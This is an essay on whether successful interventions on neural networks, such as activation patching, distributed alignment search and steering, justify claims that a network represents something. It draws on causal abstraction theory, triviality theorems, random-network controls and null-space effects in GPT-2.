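# Whether successful interventions on a narrow range of tasks show that a neural network represents something

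## The step from a successful intervention to an internal representation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the parts and processes inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour, and they often describe what they find as representations. For example, they might say that a state in a language model represents that the subject of the sentence is plural, or that a state in a game-playing network represents that a square is empty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends that the field use the term in its philosophical sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. The state that represents is called the vehicle, and what it represents is called the content.

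Much of the evidence for claims that a neural network represents something comes from interventions. A researcher changes a state inside the network, the output changes as if the network now took something else to be true, and the researcher concludes that the state represents that thing. The observation supports this conclusion only with several further assumptions, which are easy to leave unstated.

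### Activations and probes

A network computes in stages. In the notation of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a small network takes an input X, computes H₁ = f₁(X) and then H₂ = f₂(H₁), and outputs Y = f₃(H₂). H₁ and H₂ are activations, the lists of numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input. In a language model, the input is a piece of text, each layer computes an activation at each word or fragment of a word, and the output is a probability for every possible next word. Researchers with access to the network can record all of these numbers, but the numbers aren't labeled with what, if anything, they represent.

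One way to attach labels is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input (whether the subject is plural, say) from an activation alone. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activation contains information about the property, but the network may not use that information. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

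*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a toy network that adds three integers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units have the values i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the second. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, but a researcher could set that unit to any number without changing the output. The researchers found a similar gap in a network that wasn't built to illustrate it. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and probed it for the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases. They could recover this information from nearly every location they probed, but their interventions showed that it made a difference at only a few.

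### Interchange interventions and steering

An intervention sets all or part of an activation to a chosen value while the network runs. The most useful kind here, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, takes that value from another run. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers first run a model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the Germany run but overwrite one activation with its stored value from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried something that matters for the answer. The prompt that the model is processing is called the base input, and the prompt that supplies the stored value is called the source input.

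The method does more than find important parts of a network, because a hypothesis about what a state represents predicts a particular output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that some location holds the sum of the first two. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base value at that location with the source value should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held the third number instead, the output would be 9, and if it held the full total, the output would be 15. All three results differ from 6, so knowing only that the output changed would not show which hypothesis was right.

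Properties such as grammatical number need not sit in a single unit or a tidy group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore swap directions. Think of an activation as a point in a space with one axis per unit; a direction may run at an angle to all of the axes. For a single direction u of length 1, with a the activation on the base input and a′ the activation on the source input, the intervention replaces a with

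a + (a′·u − a·u)u

so that the component along u comes from the source and everything at right angles to u stays put. The researchers find the directions by an automatic search for swaps that have the predicted effects. Since the search selects for success, success on the examples it used is weak evidence, and the fair test is on new ones.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units have the values 0.45p + 0.05q and 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1. One hypothesis is that the first unit carries p and the second carries q. A researcher can test this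 by running the network on (false, true) and replacing the first unit's value with its value from (true, false). The hypothesis predicts "true", because p and q should now both be true, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the network outputs "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each unit, which gives 32 interventions, and 6 of them fail in this way. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25 per cent, even though the network gets all four possible inputs right without intervention.

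Steering is a cruder method, in which researchers add a fixed vector v, multiplied by some strength α, to the activation on every input, so that a becomes a + αv, and check whether behaviour changes in the way they want. They use no source input, and usually predict only that some behaviour will increase. They also choose α, and can push an activation well past any value it takes on ordinary text.

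### An invented experiment

The following example and its numbers are invented. Researchers suspect that one direction in a language model's activations carries the subject's grammatical number, singular or plural. They write prompts that begin "The key ..." or "The keys ...", followed by a short phrase such as "to the cabinet", and record only whether the model gives a higher probability to "is" or "are" as the next word. Without intervention, the model gets the verb right on every prompt. The researchers then carry out 100 interchange interventions, each time replacing the value along that direction with the value from a prompt whose subject has the opposite number. If the direction carries number, the model's preferred verb should switch, and it does in 96 of the 100 cases.

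IIA = 96/100 = 0.96

How impressive this is depends partly on the choice of pairs. Every pair here differs in number, so an intervention that did nothing would score zero. If half the pairs had agreed in number, it would have scored 50 per cent, because the hypothesis predicts no change for those pairs. Geiger and colleagues avoided this inflation in their BERT experiments by computing success rates from interventions that should change the output. The four failures may be noise if they are scattered, but if all four prompts put a plural noun just before the verb ("The key to the cabinets"), they are evidence about the mechanism.

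The experiment is narrow because it uses one sentence frame and measures one output. The researchers have not tested "The keys that the man lost", the choice between "has" and "have", or whether the model writes "it" or "they" in the next sentence. A high IIA does not make up for this, because it is an average over only the tests the researchers ran.

Real experiments come close to this one. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used sentences like "The skater that the officer loves is/are happy", with 1,750 sentences for each construction. The experimenters hid the verb from BERT, altered BERT's activation at the gap, and measured which verb form it then preferred. The property they altered, however, was whether a word is inside a relative clause. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, describes such work as "preliminary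 evidence" for claims about what language models represent. That seems about right, but it leaves open what would make the evidence sufficient.

### The argument in six premises

Let D be the tasks tested (the inputs, the interventions and the measured outputs), s the state, and C the content researchers attribute to s. The reasoning is as follows.

1. Over the tasks D, intervening on s has the effects one would expect if s carried the content C.
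2. These effects show what s does in the network's ordinary operation.
3. No rival mechanism explains the results as well.
4. Playing that role is enough for s to represent something.
5. The content of s is C, and not something else that coincides with C throughout D.
6. The evidence supports the claim over the whole range for which researchers assert it.

Conclusion: the network really represents C.

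The experiment more or less directly establishes only premise 1, and even then someone has to decide how high the IIA must be. The other five premises need separate support.

Premise 2 can fail while premise 1 holds. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a direction in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that strongly and consistently produced plural verbs when set to a high value. Their test sentences were of the type "The man that the dog sees ...", where the verb has to agree with "man" across an intervening clause. Without intervention, the direction's values on these sentences followed the number of "dog" instead. So the direction can control the verb, but the model does not use it for this kind of agreement. Interchange interventions are less prone to this problem than steering because the inserted value comes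 from a real run, but they can still create combinations of values that no input produces, such as 0.45 in one unit and 0.5 in the other in the "p and q" network.

A different mechanism could also explain the result of the invented experiment. The model might have no general marker for plural, and the direction might only distinguish "key" from "keys", with a later layer looking up the verb that goes with each. Because the tests use only one noun, the swap would succeed either way. Geiger and colleagues found a real case in 2023, in which a state in a language model behaved, with an IIA of 100 per cent, like a record of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that the state consisted of two separate records of which words were present.

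Premise 4 is more philosophical than experimental. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that, at least in some cases, a vehicle's causal role captures its content well. Millière and Buckner report a stricter standard from mainstream theories of representation, under which a state must carry the information, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong.

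If the direction does represent something, it could represent that the subject is plural, that the first noun is plural, or that the next verb should be "are". In the "key" prompts these always go together, so no swap among those prompts can distinguish them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces a general form of this problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A dog causes a pattern of light, which causes an image on the retina, which causes a brain state, and the causal chain does not by itself settle which of the earlier links the brain state is about. Solinsky and Pakhomov met the problem in practice when one candidate marker of plural nouns responded mainly to plural nouns for people, such as "children". They also warn against testing a single pair of verbs, because "is" and "are" have other uses in English, such as helping to form "is running", and a direction that affects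 those uses could be mistaken for one that carries number. Their own measure uses 367 pairs.

The narrowness of an experiment most obviously weakens the argument at premise 6, but the problem is also easiest to fix there, since researchers can always claim less. Geiger and colleagues found that their hypothesis about BERT held on part of their sample of sentence pairs, and they limited their claim about what the states encode to that part.

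### Three conclusions of different strength

A researcher can claim less in more than one way, however. The weakest conclusion is that inserting the plural value changes "is" to "are" in sentences of this kind. Premise 1 is enough for this claim about control, and an engineer who only wants to change the verb may need nothing more. A stronger conclusion is that the direction represents a plural subject within D, that is, when the model processes "key" prompts and the output in question is "is" or "are". This also requires premises 2 to 5, but premise 6 then needs no evidence from outside D. The strongest conclusion is that the direction represents a plural subject wherever the model deals with one. An IIA of 0.96 on one sentence frame is good evidence for control and some evidence for a representation within D, but very little evidence for the strongest conclusion, which would need tests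 on other nouns, constructions and outputs.

People who agree about every experiment can still disagree about the word "really" in the conclusion. Realism about representations is the view that correct representational claims describe states the network has, regardless of who describes it. Local realism accepts this within a stated domain, such as the "key" prompts, and takes no position beyond it. Instrumentalism is the view that representational claims are tools for prediction and control and need not describe such states. Williams and colleagues come close to instrumentalism when they propose to judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it matches the network's "real" structure. An instrumentalist could keep calling the direction a plural marker as long as the label helped predict the verb.

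## When a network counts as running a given algorithm

Premise 1 refers to the effects one would expect if the state s carried the content C. In the three-number example, those expectations came from an algorithm that adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. Researchers usually take an IIA near 100 per cent as grounds for saying that the network runs the algorithm. But they have to decide which change to the activations corresponds to changing a given variable in the algorithm, and if they can choose freely, they can get a near-perfect score from a network with random weights.

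### Causal models and causal abstraction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. In the models considered here, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so all the values can be computed in order from the inputs. Neural networks fit this description, with units as variables and weighted sums as rules, and so do most algorithms. Run(M) is the full list of values that results from running the model M.

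An intervention on a model replaces one or more of its rules. A hard intervention, such as an interchange intervention, replaces a variable's rule with a constant, so the variable keeps that value whatever happens upstream.

Causal abstraction relates a detailed model L, such as a network, to a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. It needs two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The pair is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i in some agreed set,

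τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Lᵢ is L after the intervention i. In other words, a researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm, and will end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore has to get right what the network would do under intervention as well as what it does when left alone.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which τ consists of a separate map for each variable of H. Researchers sort the variables of L into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of H, and drop any left over. Each map takes the values in one group to a value of the matching variable in H, so each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate part of the network.

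### A network small enough to check by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates the definition with the hierarchical equality task, which is to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces are alike, and so are a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown, but a pair of diamonds and a smile with a frown are not. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations, and humans and chimpanzees can do it, though pigeons have not managed it.

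The obvious algorithm takes four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. It sets B₁ to 1 if A₁ = A₂ and to 0 otherwise, does the same for B₂ with A₃ and A₄, and sets the answer C to 1 if B₁ = B₂.

The network takes inputs x₁ to x₄ and uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

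Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. With inputs of 0 and 1, p is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it doesn't, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds the first two of these, gives the other two a weight of −0.99, and applies ReLU again:

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
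|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | alike |

To show that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network, we match each A to the x with the same number. We match B₁ to the pair h₁ and h₂, setting B₁ to 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and match B₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. We match C to y, setting C to 1 if y is 0 or less and 0 otherwise. We leave out the second hidden layer because it has no counterpart in the algorithm.

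Suppose we do an interchange intervention with the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair is equal and the second is not. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), y is 0.01, and the answer is "not alike". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and whose answer is also "not alike". Replacing h₁ and h₂ in the base run with their values from the source run gives (1, 0, 0, 1). Then p and q are both 1, y is 0, and the answer becomes "alike". The algorithm also gives "alike", since B₁ is now 0 and B₂ was already 0. Neither run gave this answer without the intervention, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's answer.

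Even in this simple example, the network matches the algorithm only under some interventions. If someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, the map gives B₁ = 1 because the two are equal, but the network adds them and gets p = 2, as if the pair were very unequal. If the second pair is equal, y is 0.02 and the network outputs "not alike", while the algorithm gives "alike". No input makes both units positive at once, and the definition allows the maps to leave such values out. The claim that the network runs the algorithm then covers only interventions that avoid those values.

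### The same circuit with different variables

The paper's next, more troubling example is a circuit that does the same task with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, like B₁ before. D₂ is the answer to the whole task, which the circuit computes from all four inputs in one step, and C copies it. The circuit has no intermediate variable for the second pair, and D₁ makes no difference to the answer.

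One can still translate this circuit into the original algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This works because the overall answer and the status of the first pair together determine the status of the second. For example, if the pairs are alike and the first is unequal, the second must be unequal too. The translation is one-to-one, so it loses no information, and it turns the circuit's rules into the algorithm's.

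This depends on more complex interventions in the circuit. Setting B₁ to 0 in the algorithm changes one variable, but the matching operation in the circuit fixes D₁ at 0 and also gives D₂ a new rule, under which it ignores the first pair and is 1 exactly when A₃ and A₄ differ. So an intervention supposedly about the first pair also replaces the rule that produces the circuit's answer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls this two-step procedure of redescribing the variables one-to-one and then grouping them abstraction-under-translation. Its central principle is that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. This condition is necessary, but it is not sufficient if, as many people would say, the second circuit does not compare the second pair at all.

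### Distributed alignment search

Forbidding translations would rule out such cases, but real networks would then fail too. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and could not find any grouping of its hidden units that matched the algorithm. They found a match after rotating the space of activations, which means describing each activation with a new set of axes.

They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which automates the choice of translation. Researchers decide which layer to test and how many coordinates to reserve for each variable of the algorithm. They start with an invertible function φ, the alignment map, and apply it to the activations from a base run and a source run. They replace the reserved coordinates of the base with those of the source, apply the inverse of φ to get an ordinary activation, and let the network finish its run. Then they compare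 the output with the algorithm's output under the matching intervention and adjust φ slightly to reduce the mismatch. After many rounds, they freeze φ and measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. If φ is a rotation and the variable has one coordinate, the procedure is equivalent to swapping activations along a single direction, as in the formula with u in the previous section.

DAS evaluates φ only by the outputs it leads to. Those outputs are the only link between the reserved coordinates and the variable, so what a successful intervention shows depends on which functions φ is allowed to be.

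Most researchers use rotations or similar linear maps because they accept the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations (a single direction is the simplest case). One argument for it, familiar from neuroscience, is that later parts of a system can easily read out information in this form. The evidence is mixed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which language models placed the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, linear or not.

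### Why every algorithm for a task fits every network

Sutter and colleagues proved what follows if one takes the definition at its word. Take any network and any algorithm for the task that the network performs. Under five assumptions, there are alignment maps for its layers that make every interchange intervention come out exactly as the algorithm predicts. This includes chains of interventions, in which the inserted value itself comes from a run with an earlier intervention. The assumptions are:

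1. The inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a numbered list, even if the list never ends. All finite strings of text are countable.
2. Every layer is input-injective: two different inputs never produce the same activation there, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer is output-surjective: for each possible output, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network rank that output strictly first.
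4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order of layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

These conditions are fairly ordinary. The researchers also proved that a transformer (the usual design of a language model) with random weights is input-injective with probability 1, ignoring numerical rounding. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some words first, but this seems rare in practice.

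The proof relies on the fact that ordinary inputs produce only countably many activations at a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. One can therefore recode the layer so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole activation, and hence the input. A look-up table can then give the value of any variable of the algorithm from any coordinate.

Suppose a researcher now swaps one coordinate between two different runs. No ordinary run produces the resulting mixture, so whoever builds the map is free to choose which activation it stands for. The swapped coordinate identifies the source input and the spare coordinate identifies the base input, and together they determine what the algorithm would output after the corresponding intervention. By output-surjectivity, at least one activation makes the network give that output. Because the network is continuous, all activations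 close enough to that one do the same, so the builder can assign an unused one to the mixture. Every intervention succeeds because the builder chose its activation to give the algorithm's output.

For the base and source inputs in the worked example, such a map could pair the mixture with any activation that makes the network answer "alike". The network wouldn't need to compare the first pair with anything, because the comparison would already have happened when the map was built. Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting, and it does not show that anyone could find such a map from a limited number of examples.

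### Alignment with networks that cannot do the task

Their experiments suggest that one often can. They compared three kinds of alignment map: the identity, which leaves individual neurons as they are; linear maps; and non-linear maps built from small invertible neural networks of adjustable size.

The researchers trained a three-layer network with 16 units per layer on hierarchical equality, and it reached over 99 per cent accuracy. With linear maps, the algorithm that first checks both pairs matched the network well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Researchers usually rely on such differences between layers to say where in a network a variable is located. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The researchers then tested the same algorithm on untrained networks with random weights. In the best of five attempts, the most complex map reached an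 IIA of over 80 per cent.

Their second task was indirect object identification. A model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the output name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random. The trained 31-million and 70-million models scored somewhat lower than their untrained versions, possibly because the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract information.

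These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. One exception was a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent under every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the information was present and the non-linear map was too small to use it. So researchers cannot always find the maps that the theorem guarantees, but they can find enough of them that a high IIA under a flexible map is very weak support for premise 1.

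One warning sign is an IIA higher than the network's accuracy without intervention. If a network can't do a task until someone swaps part of its activation through a fitted map, the map is probably doing the task. Sutter and colleagues sometimes saw IIAs this high with linear maps too.

### The older triviality arguments

Philosophers met a version of this problem decades earlier. On Hilary Putnam's 1967 account, a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the states of a computational model so that the two sequences match. This condition is too easy to satisfy. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun, and someone could label them with the successive states of any program. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind to claim that it is close to meaningless to say a physical system implements a computation.

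David Chalmers gave the best-known reply in 1996. He required the computation's states to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts to mirror those among the components. The labelled rock fails this test because its labels record only the states it actually went through and don't determine what would have happened if one component had been different.

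Causal abstraction was supposed to be a precise version of such a demand. It covers interventions and assigns separate coordinates to separate variables. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out, the theorem is therefore a stronger triviality argument than the originals, since its trivial result holds even when the causal and counterfactual conditions are met. A defender of Chalmers could object that the coordinates of a recoded activation are not real parts of anything. But if only neurons and groups of neurons are real parts, then the trained network that needed a rotation, which was supposed to be a genuine case of implementation, doesn't implement the algorithm either.

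### Restricting the maps

The most direct fix is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's look-up tables are highly non-linear, so the proof no longer applies. Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the experiments. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to do the name task around training step 3,000. The largest non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA from the beginning of training, while IIA under linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

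It is hard to justify allowing only linear maps. Networks compute non-linear functions, and nothing guarantees that they store every variable linearly. If a network encodes a variable non-linearly, linear DAS will miss it and may lead researchers to reject a correct hypothesis. Using linear DAS to test the linear representation hypothesis would also be circular, because the method assumes the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues say that their Pythia results incline them towards linearity, but admit that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linearity is also not a complete safeguard, since earlier researchers sometimes got above-chance results from random networks with standard methods of this kind.

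A more flexible policy is to permit any map but penalize complexity. The Pythia experiment shows how this could work. Before training, only the larger non-linear maps matched the algorithm. Smaller ones were enough later in training, and by the end a linear map came close. The falling complexity may well mean that the network was taking over the algorithm's work from the map. But to reach a verdict, researchers would need to know how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and nobody has a principled way to decide that. Researchers who used probes had the same argument some years earlier, over whether a powerful probe finds information or just learns the task, and never settled it. The title of Sutter and colleagues' paper refers to this dilemma, in which a strict limit on the maps may hide real structure but a loose one makes success meaningless.

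### Comparison with random networks

Researchers can make some progress without deciding which maps are legitimate if they apply the same procedure to networks that can't be running the algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) proposes a formal version of this check. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

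A researcher computes a score T for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe or the IIA of a fitted map. They then make B copies of the network with random weights, repeat the entire analysis on each one, including the fitting, and calculate

p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The Pythia results suggest that a map could give a perfect IIA on the trained network and on all 20 random copies. In that case p would be 21/21 = 1, and the perfect score would be no evidence that training had produced the algorithm.

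Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, using 20 random copies of the network each time. They trained probes to recover the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed the test. The researchers also probed a Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, and this time they kept the model's learned word embeddings in the control networks and randomized the rest. Probes on the last layers still did better than the controls. The test therefore rules out many apparent findings, but not all. The researchers did not run it on alignment maps.

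In the invented experiment with "key" and "keys", the control would be to fit a direction the same way in random copies of the model. If the copies typically managed 90 successful swaps out of 100, the original model's 96 would be much less impressive.

Passing this test is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues say. It shows that the trained network differs from a random one in some way that improves the score, but a network running a different algorithm for the same task may differ in the same way. What the test measures also depends on which weights are randomized. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights tests whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings, while randomizing all the weights tests whether training as a whole matters.

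For this reason they want to treat interpretability as statistical inference more generally. On their proposal, researchers should state three things in advance: the questions an explanation has to answer (and how much each one counts), the class of explanations they will consider, and the measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest expected error,

L(e) = E[D(q, e)],

where q is a question drawn from the chosen distribution and D is the error of e's answer to it. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, L(e) is the expected failure rate, and 1 − IIA is an estimate of it. The problem is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

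In these terms, Sutter and colleagues' theorem describes a drastic failure of identifiability. When the class of explanations includes every alignment map, all algorithms for the task that fit inside the network have zero error, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. A smaller class or a richer set of questions might distinguish between them. The framework usefully makes the assumption about maps explicit, but it doesn't determine which maps to allow, and even with linear maps, several incompatible explanations may fit one network equally well.

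### Generalization and prediction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that if the aim is to explain one precisely delimited behaviour, a map that lets researchers control the network through notions like "same shape" provides what causal explanations are supposed to provide. The interventions are modular, so researchers can change the variable for the first pair and leave the other alone. On this view, the theorem's guarantee that such a map always exists is welcome, and the paper is inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as sufficient for implementation.

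This overrates the kind of control involved. The maps from the proof let researchers make the network output whatever the algorithm would, but researchers have to run the algorithm first to build the maps, so they learn nothing about the network that they didn't put in. The paper suggests that the required interventions may be too hard to find in practice, and reports that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding them. That doesn't fit well with the near-perfect scores in every layer of one network and at every size of another.

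Its better answer is that explanations should help predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child passes the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If she runs the algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also pass with shapes and arrows. If she fails, whatever state stood for "the faces match" represented sameness only within a limited domain. In a similar test, a language model could judge whether a price lies between two others, first in Canadian dollars and then in Turkish lira. The paper cites work from 2025 in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task like this.

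Prediction also gives a reason to prefer linear maps, or whatever maps suit the system. An existing algorithm can only help with a new input if the network itself converts that input into the right internal values. We have reason to expect this when the map follows the network's own way of encoding things, but not otherwise. The right restriction on maps might therefore differ between a brain and a language model, and finding it would require studying how each system works and learns.

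Generalization is probably the most promising of these replies, but it needs more than ordinary held-out tests. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on inputs that they had not used for fitting, and their non-linear maps scored well even on random networks. They acknowledge that they can't yet explain this. The map on the name task did fail when the test sentences shared no names with the fitting sentences. So the new cases have to differ from the old ones in some relevant respect, and the researcher has to decide which respects are relevant before knowing how the network works. A failure could mean either that the network doesn't run the algorithm or that it does but the fitted map relies on particular names. To tell which, the researcher has to try again with a simpler map or a wider range of names.

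## Interventions that work by a route the network does not normally use

If researchers allow only linear maps, check their result against random networks, and still get a high IIA on new inputs, they have good evidence for premise 1. But an intervention puts the network in a state that it may never reach by itself, and in that state a signal can travel through connections that otherwise carry nothing. The researchers would then have found a way to control the output without learning how the network normally produces it, and premise 2 would be false.

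### A dormant unit in a three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ is causally disconnected, since nothing downstream uses it. The unit h₂ is dormant: it is 0 for every input, but the output would change if something set it to another value. On ordinary runs, only h₃ carries the input to the output.

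If researchers replace h₃ with its value from a run on another input x′, the output becomes x′, as one would expect. Suppose they instead swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The source activation has the value x′/√2 along this direction and the base activation has x/√2, so the swap adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden units become

(x + (x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

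and the output is 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

For example, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The swap works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent, even though h₃ keeps its old value. The two runs differ in h₁, which does not affect the output, and swapping along the diagonal transfers half of that difference to h₂, which does. Swapping h₁ alone would not change the output because its weight is zero, and swapping h₂ alone would change nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

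### A direction in GPT-2 that changes the answer

Language models have many dimensions in which this can happen. At each word, GPT-2 Small passes a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. The components of each layer read from this list and add their results to it. One kind of component, the MLP layer, computes 3,072 hidden activations and multiplies them by a matrix to get 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the result. They make up the matrix's null space, and changes within it are like changes to h₁. The directions at right angles to the null space make up the row space.

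Makelov and colleagues used the indirect object task from the previous section. In a typical sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model must supply "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads move information between words, and some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but as a whole it seemed to contribute almost nothing.

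The researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in this MLP's hidden activations, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped the values along each direction between sentences that differed only in that order, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". They recorded how often it did, and how much the swap reduced the log odds of "Mary" over "John". A reduction of 100 per cent would make the two names equally likely, and a larger one would make "John" more likely.

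| What the intervention replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

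Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the intervention's effect, though it should have made little difference if the direction carried the signal in the ordinary way. Replacing all the hidden activations, which include everything along that direction, even made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests.

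Because the MLP might store the order of the names in more than one dimension, the researchers also swapped 100 dimensions at once. The pattern was the same, with a reduction of 62 per cent that fell to 17 per cent once they separated the null-space and row-space parts. They also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change that the swap caused in its output to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the model's preference even more than the original one. Training can't have stored anything in random weights, so the success of such a direction is little evidence of what the trained MLP does.

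Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The information in the residual stream also reaches the MLP's hidden activations, so some null-space direction will usually correlate with it. Another direction can usually write the right signal back to the residual stream, because the output matrix can produce any list of 768 numbers. A search for a successful swap only has to combine these two directions.

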